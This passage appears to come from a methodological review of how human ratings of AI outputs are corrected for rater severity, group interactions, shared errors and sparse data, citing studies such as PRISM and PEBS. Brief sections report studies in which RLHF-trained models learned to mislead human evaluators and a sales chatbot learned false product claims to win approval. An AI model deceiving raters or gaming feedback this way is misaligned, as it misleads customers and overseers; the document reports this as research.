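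| | Political answers | Medical answers | Estimated severity | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 and 6 |

An additive severity term removes the first pattern completely. It doesn't change the second, because rater 2 is no harsher than the panel on average. To describe rater 2, we need an interaction, which is an extra term for each combination of rater and topic:

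xᵢⱼ = θᵢ − sⱼ + bⱼₜ + εᵢⱼ

Here t is the topic of output i, and each rater's b terms average to zero across topics. Rater 2 has a b of −1 for politics and +1 for medicine. If system A is better at medical questions and system B at political ones, rater 2 will favour A more than rater 1 does, even after the severity correction.

### Testing for interactions

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, describe three ways to test for interactions with the many-facet Rasch model:

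- Fit the model separately to each topic, keep the difficulties of the questions fixed, and compare each rater's severity across topics.
- Add a term for each combination of rater and topic, and use a t-test to check whether it differs from zero.
- Add a term for each combination of rater group and topic, and use a chi-squared test to check whether it improves the model's fit.

In the example, rater 2's scores differ by two points between the topics. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the rater scores eight answers per topic, the standard error of this difference is √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5. The difference is then four standard errors from zero. With two answers per topic, it would be only two standard errors from zero.

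Sachdeva and colleagues applied the tests to the hate speech dataset described earlier, in which "severe" raters see less hate. They compared comments aimed at Black people with comments aimed at white people, using 4,276 raters who had seen both. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black, with the comment's estimated hatefulness held constant. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Most individual interactions were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only about six comments per rater.

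A statistically significant interaction can also be small. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour from the same dataset. The interaction between a rater's race and a comment's content was highly significant, but it explained only 1.9% of the variance left after accounting for race and content separately.

None of these tests can show whether an interaction reflects errors or values, because either could produce the same scores. Rater 2's high scores for medical answers may come from missing wrong doses or from valuing plain language. Their low scores for political answers may come from disliking one party or from knowing the subject well.

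Sachdeva and colleagues write of "sensitivity" instead of bias because the comments have no agreed true score. But they also reject sensitivity that supports white supremacy, and that judgement rests on a moral standard, not on the model. An interaction between a rater and a social group also doesn't prove that the rater is drawing on lived experience, since AI raters show such interactions too. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine AI raters on comments about 14 social groups, and 82 of the 126 interactions were significant.

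Researchers need other evidence to interpret an interaction. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), for example, gave each of 857 raters a separate Rasch score for comments about each of eight social groups and compared these scores with the raters' statements about how warm and competent they considered each group. Asking raters for their reasons or checking factual claims could also help, although people's explanations of their choices are often unreliable.

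### Item features and rater characteristics together

Raters' characteristics can also interact with the wording of a text. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of offensive or hateful language, with more than 205,000 ratings by over 8,000 people. They considered over 300 features of the texts, such as the number of slurs, and up to 19 characteristics of the raters, such as age and political views.

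Their models predicted each rating from the text features, the rater characteristics and the interactions between them. Each rater and each text also had its own baseline, as in the linear mixed models described earlier. Because there were hundreds of possible effects, the researchers used a statistical method that shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect as surviving this shrinkage if its 90% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 90% probability, according to the model) excluded zero.

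The table shows the results for the two datasets they analysed in full:

| | POPQUORN (offensiveness) | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 13,036 | 17,693 |
| Raters | 262 | 1,385 |
| Effects considered | 455 | 677 |
| Surviving text features | 5 | 11 |
| Surviving rater characteristics | 0 | 0 |
| Surviving interactions | 2 | 4 |

No rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but some mattered in combination with the wording of the text or with another characteristic. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In the hate speech data, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals.

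Some interactions may be accidents of sampling. In the hate speech data, Hindu raters happened to receive more comments with slang and misspellings, and tended to rate them as not hateful. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of a third dataset, D3code, into two random halves, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both.

A reanalysis of POPQUORN first used a model with a baseline for each text but not for each rater, and 14 of 16 demographic effects were significant. None were significant after rater baselines were added. The estimates hardly changed, but they became much less certain. The coefficient for Black raters went from 0.18 to 0.19, while its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16, because the first model had treated thousands of ratings from 262 people as independent. The sample is too small to establish differences between demographic groups, but the result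 doesn't show that the groups rate alike.

The models gave each rater a separate baseline but did not estimate each rater's own reaction to each text feature. They could therefore detect patterns shared by people of a certain age or ideology, but not the personal pattern of someone like rater 2.

### Reweighting a panel to match a population

If groups have different views, the average depends on who was asked. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, are younger and more often white than the general population. Survey researchers correct for such imbalances by poststratification, which gives each group a weight:

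weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the panel

Suppose 80 of 100 raters are under 40, but only half of the target population is. Younger raters get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 30% of the younger raters and 60% of the older ones call a reply harmful, the unweighted figure is 36% and the weighted figure is 45%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 100 raters provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones, using the standard approximation of the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

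Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, used a simulation to test whether weighting ratings can correct an unrepresentative panel. People who were more likely to call tweets offensive made up half of the population but only a third of the panel, so the researchers counted each of their ratings twice. A classifier trained on the corrected data predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a representative panel. The correction hardly changed accuracy on yes-or-no labels, and it didn't help with hate speech on the full set of tweets, perhaps because positive labels were rare. The simulation also favoured the method, because it had only two kinds of rater and the researchers knew which kind each rater was.

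Weighting reduces bias only if the traits used for the weights are related to the ratings. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) states the main assumption, which is that people with the same recorded traits respond alike in the panel and in the population. That assumption fails if 60-year-old crowd workers judge chatbots differently from other 60-year-olds. Every combination of traits in the population must also occur in the panel, because weighting can't add ratings from groups that are missing from it.

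Researchers also have to choose the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed AI users, who are younger and more educated than other adults. Weighting the responses to match all adults would have added bias, because the survey was meant to describe AI users. For a question about harm to the public, all adults might be the better target.

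Poststratification produces an average, so it doesn't satisfy strong perspectivists. A group that makes up 5% of the population gets 5% of the weight, even when the comment being rated is aimed at that group.

### Separating scale use from points of view

People who correct ratings reply that they can remove differences in how raters use the scale while keeping differences of opinion. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, for example, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) estimate each rater's strictness and adjust the comments' scores for it. They also keep the estimates, so that a model can predict how a strict or lenient person would label a comment. The dataset includes the raters' demographics and the groups that the comments target, so other researchers can study how the two interact.

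The reply works well for raters 1 and 2 because the correction removes rater 1's harshness and leaves rater 2's preferences intact. But this depends on both topics being equally common. If 80% of rater 2's outputs are political, the average deviation from the panel is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, so the additive model estimates a severity of 0.6. Adding 0.6 to every score changes the deviations from −1 and +1 to −0.4 and +1.6. Rater 2 then appears mildly critical of political answers and very generous towards medical ones, although their opinions haven't changed. Researchers can avoid this by including the interaction between rater and topic and giving each topic equal weight when they estimate severity, but they need to know in advance which topics matter.

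The reply also fails when a difference of opinion affects a rater's scores for every output. One rater may give high hatefulness scores out of habit, while another sincerely believes that any insult to a social group is hateful. The Rasch model treats both as equally lenient and corrects their scores in the same way. This does little harm when ranking comments, but it matters when deciding how many are unacceptable, because the answer depends partly on the second rater's moral threshold.

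Control outputs can help separate a rater's scoring habits from their opinions. If a rater who gives unusual scores on contested subjects also does so on arithmetic answers with a known number of mistakes, habit is the more likely explanation. If not, a difference of opinion is more likely. This assumes that people use the scale the same way for arithmetic as for insults, and the ratings alone aren't enough to confirm that.

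## Whether corrected results are closer to the truth

Some outputs are better or worse regardless of what anyone thinks of them. For example, a program may fail to run, or a summary may misstate the article. Correcting people's ratings of such outputs is meant to bring the ratings closer to the truth, but researchers often defend a correction with evidence of something other than accuracy.

### Three tests of a correction

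Whether a correction changes the ranking of the systems is the easiest thing to check. A change shows that the ranking depends on the choice of method, but not which ranking is right.

A harder test is whether the corrected model better predicts judgements that researchers held back when they fitted it. Better predictions are evidence that the estimated severities are real and lasting. The am-ELO and BayesJudge results described earlier mostly come from tests of this kind. But a model can also predict raters well by reproducing mistakes they all make.

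The most important test of a correction is whether it brings scores closer to true quality. The test requires outputs whose quality researchers know in some other way. The Dawid–Skene model made fewer errors than majority voting on three sets of crowd labels with known answers.

The true answers are also known in simulations. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated evaluations in which each system attempted only some of the test items and the items varied a lot in difficulty. Plain averages gave misleading rankings, while item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, recovered the true ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues simulated AI judges of differing accuracy and found that weighting their votes, using weights learned from the votes themselves, identified the true labels better than a majority vote did. The simulated judges erred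 independently, as the weighting method assumes, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

A correction can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose system B is better than system A, but A's answers are so persuasive that every rater overrates them by 0.8 points. One rater is also one point too harsh, and rates 80% of A's outputs but only 20% of B's.

| | System A | System B |
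|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Overrating by all raters | +0.8 | 0 |
| Average deduction from the harsh rater | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Raw average | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Average after correcting for severity | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The raw averages correctly rank B first, but only because two errors in A's average happen to cancel. Correcting for rater severity removes only one of these errors and wrongly puts A first. The corrected model would still predict new ratings better, because it accounts for a rater who is in fact harsh.

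### The reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for a study of training on human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had given 6,312 ratings to news summaries from 19 sources. Seventeen sources were versions of AI systems. The other two were human-written reference summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

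Raters scored accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality on seven-point scales. Their agreement was modest (weighted kappas of .31 to .50). According to the model, three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

In the raw averages, the best AI system was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries. A smaller model trained the same way came second, and a model trained on human feedback third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback, with 6.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, ranked above both T5 and the human-written references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw rankings misrepresent the systems, because some systems had lenient raters and others had raters who were unusually harsh or favoured the middle of the scale. They note,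 for example, that rater 10 gave harsh scores to the system that ranked first after the correction.

This is evidence for the first test only. The paper doesn't compare predictions of held-out ratings, and it has no outside measure of the summaries' quality. Some of the reordering also had nothing to do with raters. When the researchers fitted a second model without rater terms, the larger human-feedback model still moved from third place to second, apparently because logits had replaced average points. The paper describes its results as a proof of concept.

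### Why separate fits don't share a scale

A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted the model separately for each of the 19 sources. They had tried a single model with an extra term for each source, but it wasn't identifiable, probably because every summary belongs to exactly one source. Adding a constant to a source's term and subtracting it from the quality of each of its summaries would leave every prediction unchanged.

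Separate fits have a similar problem. As with unlinked raters, adding the same constant to every quality and every severity changes no prediction, so each fit needs its own zero point. If the constants are c_A in source A's fit and c_B in source B's, the gap between the sources' average qualities becomes:

(θ_A + c_A) − (θ_B + c_B) = (θ_A − θ_B) + (c_A − c_B)

The ranking of the sources therefore depends on how each fit sets its zero. If zero is the average quality, every source gets the same average, so the sources can't be ranked. If zero is the average severity, the comparison is fair only when the average severity of raters is the same for every source.

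For example, suppose A's true average is 1.0 logits and B's is 0.5, while A's raters have an average severity of 0.8 and B's raters 0. Setting both average severities to zero lowers A's estimate to 0.2 and leaves B's at 0.5. B now ranks first because A had harsher raters, which is the error the correction was meant to remove. Each fit also estimates its own thresholds, so the same quality estimate can correspond to different scores for different sources.

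The zero points would match if the same raters had scored every source in the same proportions. That may be roughly true here, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw. But in that case severity also cancels out of the raw averages, as in any balanced design, and correcting for it should hardly change the ranking. The large changes then probably come from something else, such as differences in centrality, the switch to logits, or noise. For each pairing of a rater and a source, the model had to estimate a severity and six thresholds from only about 22 ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that many of the centrality estimates rest on small samples.

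A better analysis would fit all the summaries together, leave out the source term, and average the estimated qualities for each source. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, researchers can interpret the many-facet model's estimates together because they share a single logit scale. Each rater would also have one severity estimate based on about 420 ratings, instead of 19 based on about 22 each. This assumes that a rater is equally severe towards every source, an assumption the separate fits did not make. Researchers would still need an outside measure of quality to show that the new ranking was closer to the truth.

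### When item response models rank systems badly

In July 2026, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*) tested how well item response models work on AI benchmarks, where AI models take the place of students sitting an exam. They simulated results under 18,000 conditions so that they knew the true values, using realistic question difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They compared four methods of estimating three common item response models.

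Some traditional methods were infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle them gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

Benchmarks differ from human evaluation in ways that limit what we can learn about raters from these results. A benchmark has thousands of questions, few AI models and usually no raters. In a rating study, outputs take the place of the AI models and raters take the place of the questions, but there are many outputs and few raters. The sample sizes needed for a benchmark therefore don't carry over to rating studies. The simulations also didn't cover severity or linkage.

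The two warnings still apply in part. Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the AI models that attempted it, and a rater's severity from the outputs the rater scored, so a rater who scored few outputs presents the same problem as a question that few models attempted. Outputs from 19 very different sources are also unlikely to follow a single normal distribution, and most raters in the OpenAI data gave mainly high scores.

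With plenty of data, the estimates can be very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark using answers from 1,000 AI models. Separate estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at .99. However, the halves were not fully independent, because the models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. And if the answer key were wrong for a question, the question would appear hard in both halves.

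### Why ratings can't reveal a shared error

More data and better estimation can't remove an error that all raters share. Suppose every rater adds b points to persuasive answers. Let pᵢ be 1 if answer i is persuasive and 0 if it isn't. The basic equation becomes:

xᵢⱼ = θᵢ + b × pᵢ − sⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Now define a new quality, θᵢ* = θᵢ + b × pᵢ. Substituting it gives:

xᵢⱼ = θᵢ* − sⱼ + εᵢⱼ

This has the same form as the basic equation, which has no bias term. Any set of ratings has the same probability whether raters overrate persuasive answers or those answers really are better, so the bias b is not identifiable. Collecting more ratings, balancing assignments, checking fit statistics or predicting held-out ratings wouldn't help. The same argument applies to the many-facet Rasch model and the Bradley–Terry model, because their quality terms can absorb a shared bonus.

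Researchers can't tell whether correcting for persuasiveness brings scores closer to the truth just by knowing which answers are persuasive. They might find that these answers score 0.8 points higher, but a well-argued answer may also be more accurate.

If some raters are more easily persuaded than others, their ratings show how much their biases differ but not how large those biases are on average. Suppose one rater gives persuasive answers 0.8 points more than another does. The first may overrate them by 1.2 points and the second by 0.4, or the first may be right and the second may underrate them by 0.8. A researcher who knew that a particular rater was unbiased could work out the other's bias, but the ratings alone don't show which rater, if either, is unbiased.

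This matters most when an AI model has more expertise in a task than its raters do. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, considers this case and assumes that people could in theory know the quality of the model's outputs. For example, a model may write code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. If all the judges lack the same knowledge, hiring more of them won't supply it. Voudouris and colleagues call this bottleneck "expertise-limited verification".

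### Evidence that raters share errors

Researchers can measure shared errors when they know the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 90 students 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and facts. They deliberately wrote questions that people tend to get wrong, and average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. On the hardest question, only 19% of students were right, so a majority vote would have been wrong, and more votes from similar students would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

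Raters also make such errors on tasks closer to AI evaluation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items with reference answers. The researchers chose tasks that both people and AI models often got wrong, including checking facts, spotting lies by AI models and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time.

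Agreement within a committee only weakly predicted whether its answer was right, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If raters erred independently and were usually right, unanimous committees would be much more reliable than divided ones.

AI assistance seemed to make the raters' errors more alike. On items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, unassisted committees were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for committees that saw a list of possible answers from Sonnet. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but a similar drop occurred with a second model and a different kind of assistance.

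Raters also share an error when they check summaries for accuracy. Many benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters accept summaries that are mostly right. If one of three sentences is false, the summary scores 0 under the strict rule, but its sentences average 0.67, and a rater may pass it.

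The researchers had five AI models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. In two benchmarks, the human labels followed the average of the sentence judgements more closely than they followed the strict rule, whichever model made the judgements. In the other two, this was true for three models. Depending on the benchmark, all five models had flagged an error in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences and confirmed errors in 61. The sample is small, but it shows that overly strict AI models weren't the only cause of the disagreement.

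Averaging also undermines the second test of a correction, because an automatic checker that overlooks isolated errors will predict these human labels better than one that applies the rule correctly. One remedy is for raters to judge each sentence and for a formula to apply the strict rule to their judgments.

Training on human ratings can worsen the errors that raters share, because it rewards whatever they overrate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave an early demonstration. After models were trained on human feedback, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on answers to questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. The models misled people far less when the training reward was more accurate.

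Raters can also share an error before they see any output. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, asked 162 people to work with an AI model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms. A web page first described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was.

Before the tasks, people who had read the inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. The quality of their work depended on which model they used, not on how it was described.

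Morabito and colleagues also tested what predicted changes in people's impressions. Two strong predictors were whether the model had met expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two measures of impressions) and users' growing confidence in their own ability to work with the model (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the work did not significantly predict changes on either measure (−0.01 and 0.11).

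The study's title overstates the contrast. An AI model scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated at only about .30 with human scores. Such a noisy measure would make quality look less important than it was. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's impression of it improved. The effect of the descriptions is more convincing, because the researchers assigned them at random.

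This effect was detectable only because different people had read different descriptions. In an ordinary evaluation, most raters may have seen the same publicity about a famous system, so comparing their ratings would not reveal the effect. Hiding the systems' names should help, although some raters may recognise a system from its style.

### Outputs with verified answers

The most direct remedy is to include some outputs whose quality researchers have established independently, which provides the information that ratings lack. Suppose a study includes 50 persuasive answers and 50 plain ones, all of known quality, and the raters' average errors vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1 point. Subtracting the average error for plain answers from that for persuasive ones estimates b, with a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. An estimate of 0.8 points would be four standard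 errors from zero, and the researchers could subtract it from the other persuasive answers' scores.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) offers some evidence that correction works. It simulated panels of 20 AI judges that all had the same bias, and used 100 or 400 human labels to learn how the judges' scores related to human ones. This largely corrected the bias, even for judges whose preferences were the opposite of people's, because reliably wrong scores can still be used to predict human ones. The correction worked less well when the judges were near-copies of each other and measured something only loosely related to human preferences. In the worst case with 400 labels, the error was about twice that of the reference panel. Human labels counted as the truth in this simulation, so researchers would need verified answers to correct human raters in the same way.

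Verified answers can also serve as feedback. In the main experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants showed no sign of learning which adviser to trust.

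However, the feedback may have taught participants which sources to trust without making them better at spotting false arguments. A good track record raised their trust in one-line hints from the AI about as much as it raised their trust in full conversations. Knowing which sources to trust would be little use to raters who don't know which system wrote an answer.

The main limitation is that the verified outputs have to resemble the ones researchers want to correct. For example, raters who are hard to fool about arithmetic may be easy to fool about medicine. Some tasks have no verified answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about such a question even when it comes from breaking down a larger problem. Breaking problems down still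 helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but according to the paper, how often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

### Later outcomes

Researchers can sometimes wait to see how an output turns out. A customer may be delighted with a chatbot's advice about televisions, then discover that the one they bought lacks a feature the chatbot promised. A rating given after delivery would reflect this, unlike one given at the end of the chat.

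Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* with a chatbot and a customer played by another AI model. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. The customer model compared the chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the customer's preferences.

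When the simulated customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. When the customer saw whether the product met the requirement before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value both rose. Liang and colleagues report that the method also improved both measures in an online study with human participants.

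The outcomes were also simulated, which avoids letting real customers make bad purchases. Even an imperfect simulator can work if the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulated outcome, because the chatbot then isn't rewarded for making customers too optimistic. But an inaccurate simulator can still reward the wrong answers, and the effects of medical advice over ten years are much harder to simulate than a missing television feature. Real outcomes avoid that problem, but they may come too late or depend on many things besides the advice.

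### Weighting by confidence

Asking raters how sure they are takes much less work than verifying answers. AISI lists as an open question whether giving more weight to confident judgements, or to raters whose confidence is well founded, would improve AI training. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes studies in which using annotators' stated confidence made combined labels more accurate, but warns that unskilled people tend to overrate themselves.

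Shared errors pose a more basic problem. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had answered questions alone and took the more confident person's answer to each question. In one experiment, people looked for the odd one out in briefly shown images. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

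Koriat then used questions about the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, including many that most people got wrong:

| | Better member of each pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions most people got right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Questions most people got wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

Choosing the more confident answer gained 3.4 percentage points on questions that most people get right and lost 6.7 on questions that most people get wrong. With these figures, the method does more harm than good if more than about a third of the questions are of the second kind. Researchers who don't know the right answers can't tell which questions those are.

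Koriat's explanation is that people feel confident when most of the considerations that come to mind favour the same answer. People with similar backgrounds think of similar considerations, so they are more confident in more popular answers. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may be more confident than someone who correctly chooses Canberra. Koriat and Yehudai (2026) note in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* that the same pattern appears for personal preferences, which have no correct answer. According to *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, the theory predicts that experts' confidence is a useful guide only if the cases that most experts get right outnumber those that most get wrong.

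Knowing a comment's source can also make people's confidence a weaker signal. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were slightly less confident when judging comments with logical fallacies than when judging sound ones (3.82 against 3.93). When a label named the comment's source, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues tried using confidence to choose between human and AI answers. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best rule for each combination, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those from whichever source was better overall. One form of AI assistance made raters more confident, so the rule chose their answers more often, but the combined answers were no more accurate than with unassisted raters.

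## How much can be learned from few judgements per rater

Most corrections need an estimate of each rater's severity, consistency or confusion matrix, but many raters give only a handful of judgements. Researchers can drop these raters, but when the am-ELO study dropped everyone with fewer than 50 votes, it discarded 87% of its data. Researchers can also use the other raters' judgements to improve the estimate for each rater. Five judgements from each of a thousand people are weak evidence about any one person but strong evidence about how much people differ, which helps researchers decide how far to trust each person's own results.

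### Why separate estimates fail

When raters score outputs of known quality, a simple estimate of a rater's severity is the average amount by which their scores fall below that quality. If the noise in one judgement has variance σ², the estimate has an error variance of σ²/n after n judgements. With σ² = 1 and four judgements, the standard error is half a point.

Let τ² be the variance of true severity between raters. If τ² = 0.25, noise and true severity contribute equally to the apparent differences between these raters. With only two judgements per rater, the error variance of each severity estimate is 0.5, so correcting every rater by their own estimate would add more error than it removes.

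Estimates of how harsh or lenient raters are mislead most for the raters who look most extreme. If 100 equally severe raters each scored four outputs, the one who looked harshest would typically appear about 1.25 points too harsh by chance alone. Correcting that person's scores for this apparent harshness would make every output they rated look about 1.25 points better than it should.

### How shrinkage works

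Shrinkage multiplies a rater's own estimate by a weight w between 0 and 1. Measure severity from the average of all raters, and let the rater's own estimate be s + e, where s is true severity and e is the error. The shrunken estimate is w(s + e), which misses the truth by we − (1 − w)s. Its expected squared error is:

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

The first term is noise that remains in the estimate, and the second is real severity that shrinkage removes. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

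w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the weights and typical (root-mean-square) errors are:

| Judgements per rater | Weight on the rater's own data | Error of the separate estimate | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Treating every rater as average would give an error of 0.50 in every row. Shrinkage helps most when raters have few judgements and makes little difference once they have 64.

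Researchers have to estimate τ² from the data. The variance of the raters' separate estimates is τ² + σ²/n on average, so subtracting σ²/n gives an estimate of τ². With four judgements per rater, the observed variance would be about 0.5, and subtracting a σ²/n of 0.25 gives an estimate of about 0.25. If the estimate is negative, researchers set it to zero and treat all raters as equally severe.

The formula also helps with the rater in the first section who gave low marks to five answers and may have been harsh or unlucky. If nobody else has rated those answers, differences in their quality count as noise. If quality has a variance of 1, σ² doubles to 2. The weight after five judgements then falls from 0.56 to 0.38, and a rater whose marks average one point low gets an estimated severity of 0.38. This works only if researchers assigned the answers at random. If the rater received only a bad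 system's answers, shrinkage can't separate the rater's severity from the system's low quality without linkage to other raters.

Shrinkage is best on average, but not for every rater. A rater who is 1.5 points harsher than average and has given four judgements will, on average, be estimated as only 0.75 points harsher, so half of that rater's severity stays in the corrected scores.

### A test on 1,394 raters

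*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage to PRISM, the collection of scores for chatbot replies described earlier. "Empirical Bayes" means estimating the amount of shrinkage from the data. Each PRISM participant has a stable identifier, so Raj could follow one person's scores across conversations.

Raj first trained a reward model on the participants' pooled preferences. PEBS then converts its reward for a reply into a prediction of the score that a particular rater would give:

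predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The offset shows how high the rater tends to score, and the slope shows how strongly their scores respond to the reward. PEBS fits both for each rater and shrinks them separately towards the population values. On the 100-point scale, the standard deviation was about 11 points for the offsets and 23.5 for the noise. The weight on a rater's own offset is therefore 0.56 with six scores, the minimum that Raj allowed, and 0.91 with 50.

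Raj fitted the method to four-fifths of each rater's scores and predicted the rest, repeating this until every score had been left out once:

| Method | Typical error on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Raw rewards, no calibration | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 2.19 points, or 8.6%, compared with one calibration for everyone. Fitting each person separately without shrinkage achieved 1.79 of those points, so shrinkage added 0.40, or 18% of the gain. The remaining error was 23 points, so the method can predict little of a person's next score.

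Shrinkage mattered more when Raj limited the number of scores per rater. PEBS beat the common calibration with five or more scores per rater, while separate fits needed 20 to match the common calibration. With about three scores, PEBS did worse than the common calibration. Shrinkage with the right weights shouldn't do worse on average, so PEBS probably used a poor estimate of the noise in slopes fitted to three points.

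The gain was smaller in stricter tests. It fell to 7.6% when Raj predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and to 5.9% when the method predicted scores from an unseen conversation. In the conversation test, P-GenRM, a rival method that sorts raters into learned types, achieved 8.1%.

#### What PEBS predicts

If a rater's slope is positive, PEBS always predicts that they will rank replies in order of reward, whatever the offset. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but PEBS still predicted 68.34% of preferences correctly both before and after shrinkage.

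PEBS therefore predicts raters' scores, not the quality of outputs. The reward comes from pooled preferences, so any error that the raters share also affects the reward. To estimate quality, researchers would have to remove each rater's offset and slope from their scores and compare the results with an outside measure. Raj didn't test this.

Raj also shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the replies, and shrinking the offsets still reduced the error. With the real rewards, shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method. Most of the improvement on PRISM therefore came from learning that some people give higher scores than others, and the rest required a reward model that could tell good replies from bad ones.

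#### Where PEBS failed

The method reduced the error by 9.7% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, and it worked with three different reward models on both datasets. It failed in some tests on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated the dataset's five kinds of score, such as helpfulness and coherence, as five "raters".

When Raj trained reward models to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error by 42% with one underlying language model, Phi-3, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. When Raj trained the latter two to predict verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by about 43%. In the two failed cases, the reward models' predictions lay within an unusually narrow range. This may explain the failures, because a slope is hard to estimate when the reward hardly varies, but Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause.

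PEBS also gained only 0.5% on MultiPref, where raters used a five-point preference scale, although Raj's formula predicted 18%. The formula assumes that differences between raters are normally distributed, and it was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets with more continuous ratings.

Even on PRISM, PEBS's predictions were worse than the common calibration's for 28% of raters. Raj warns that if people from under-represented groups give fewer scores, the method will pull their estimates more strongly towards the majority, and recommends checking how well it works for them.

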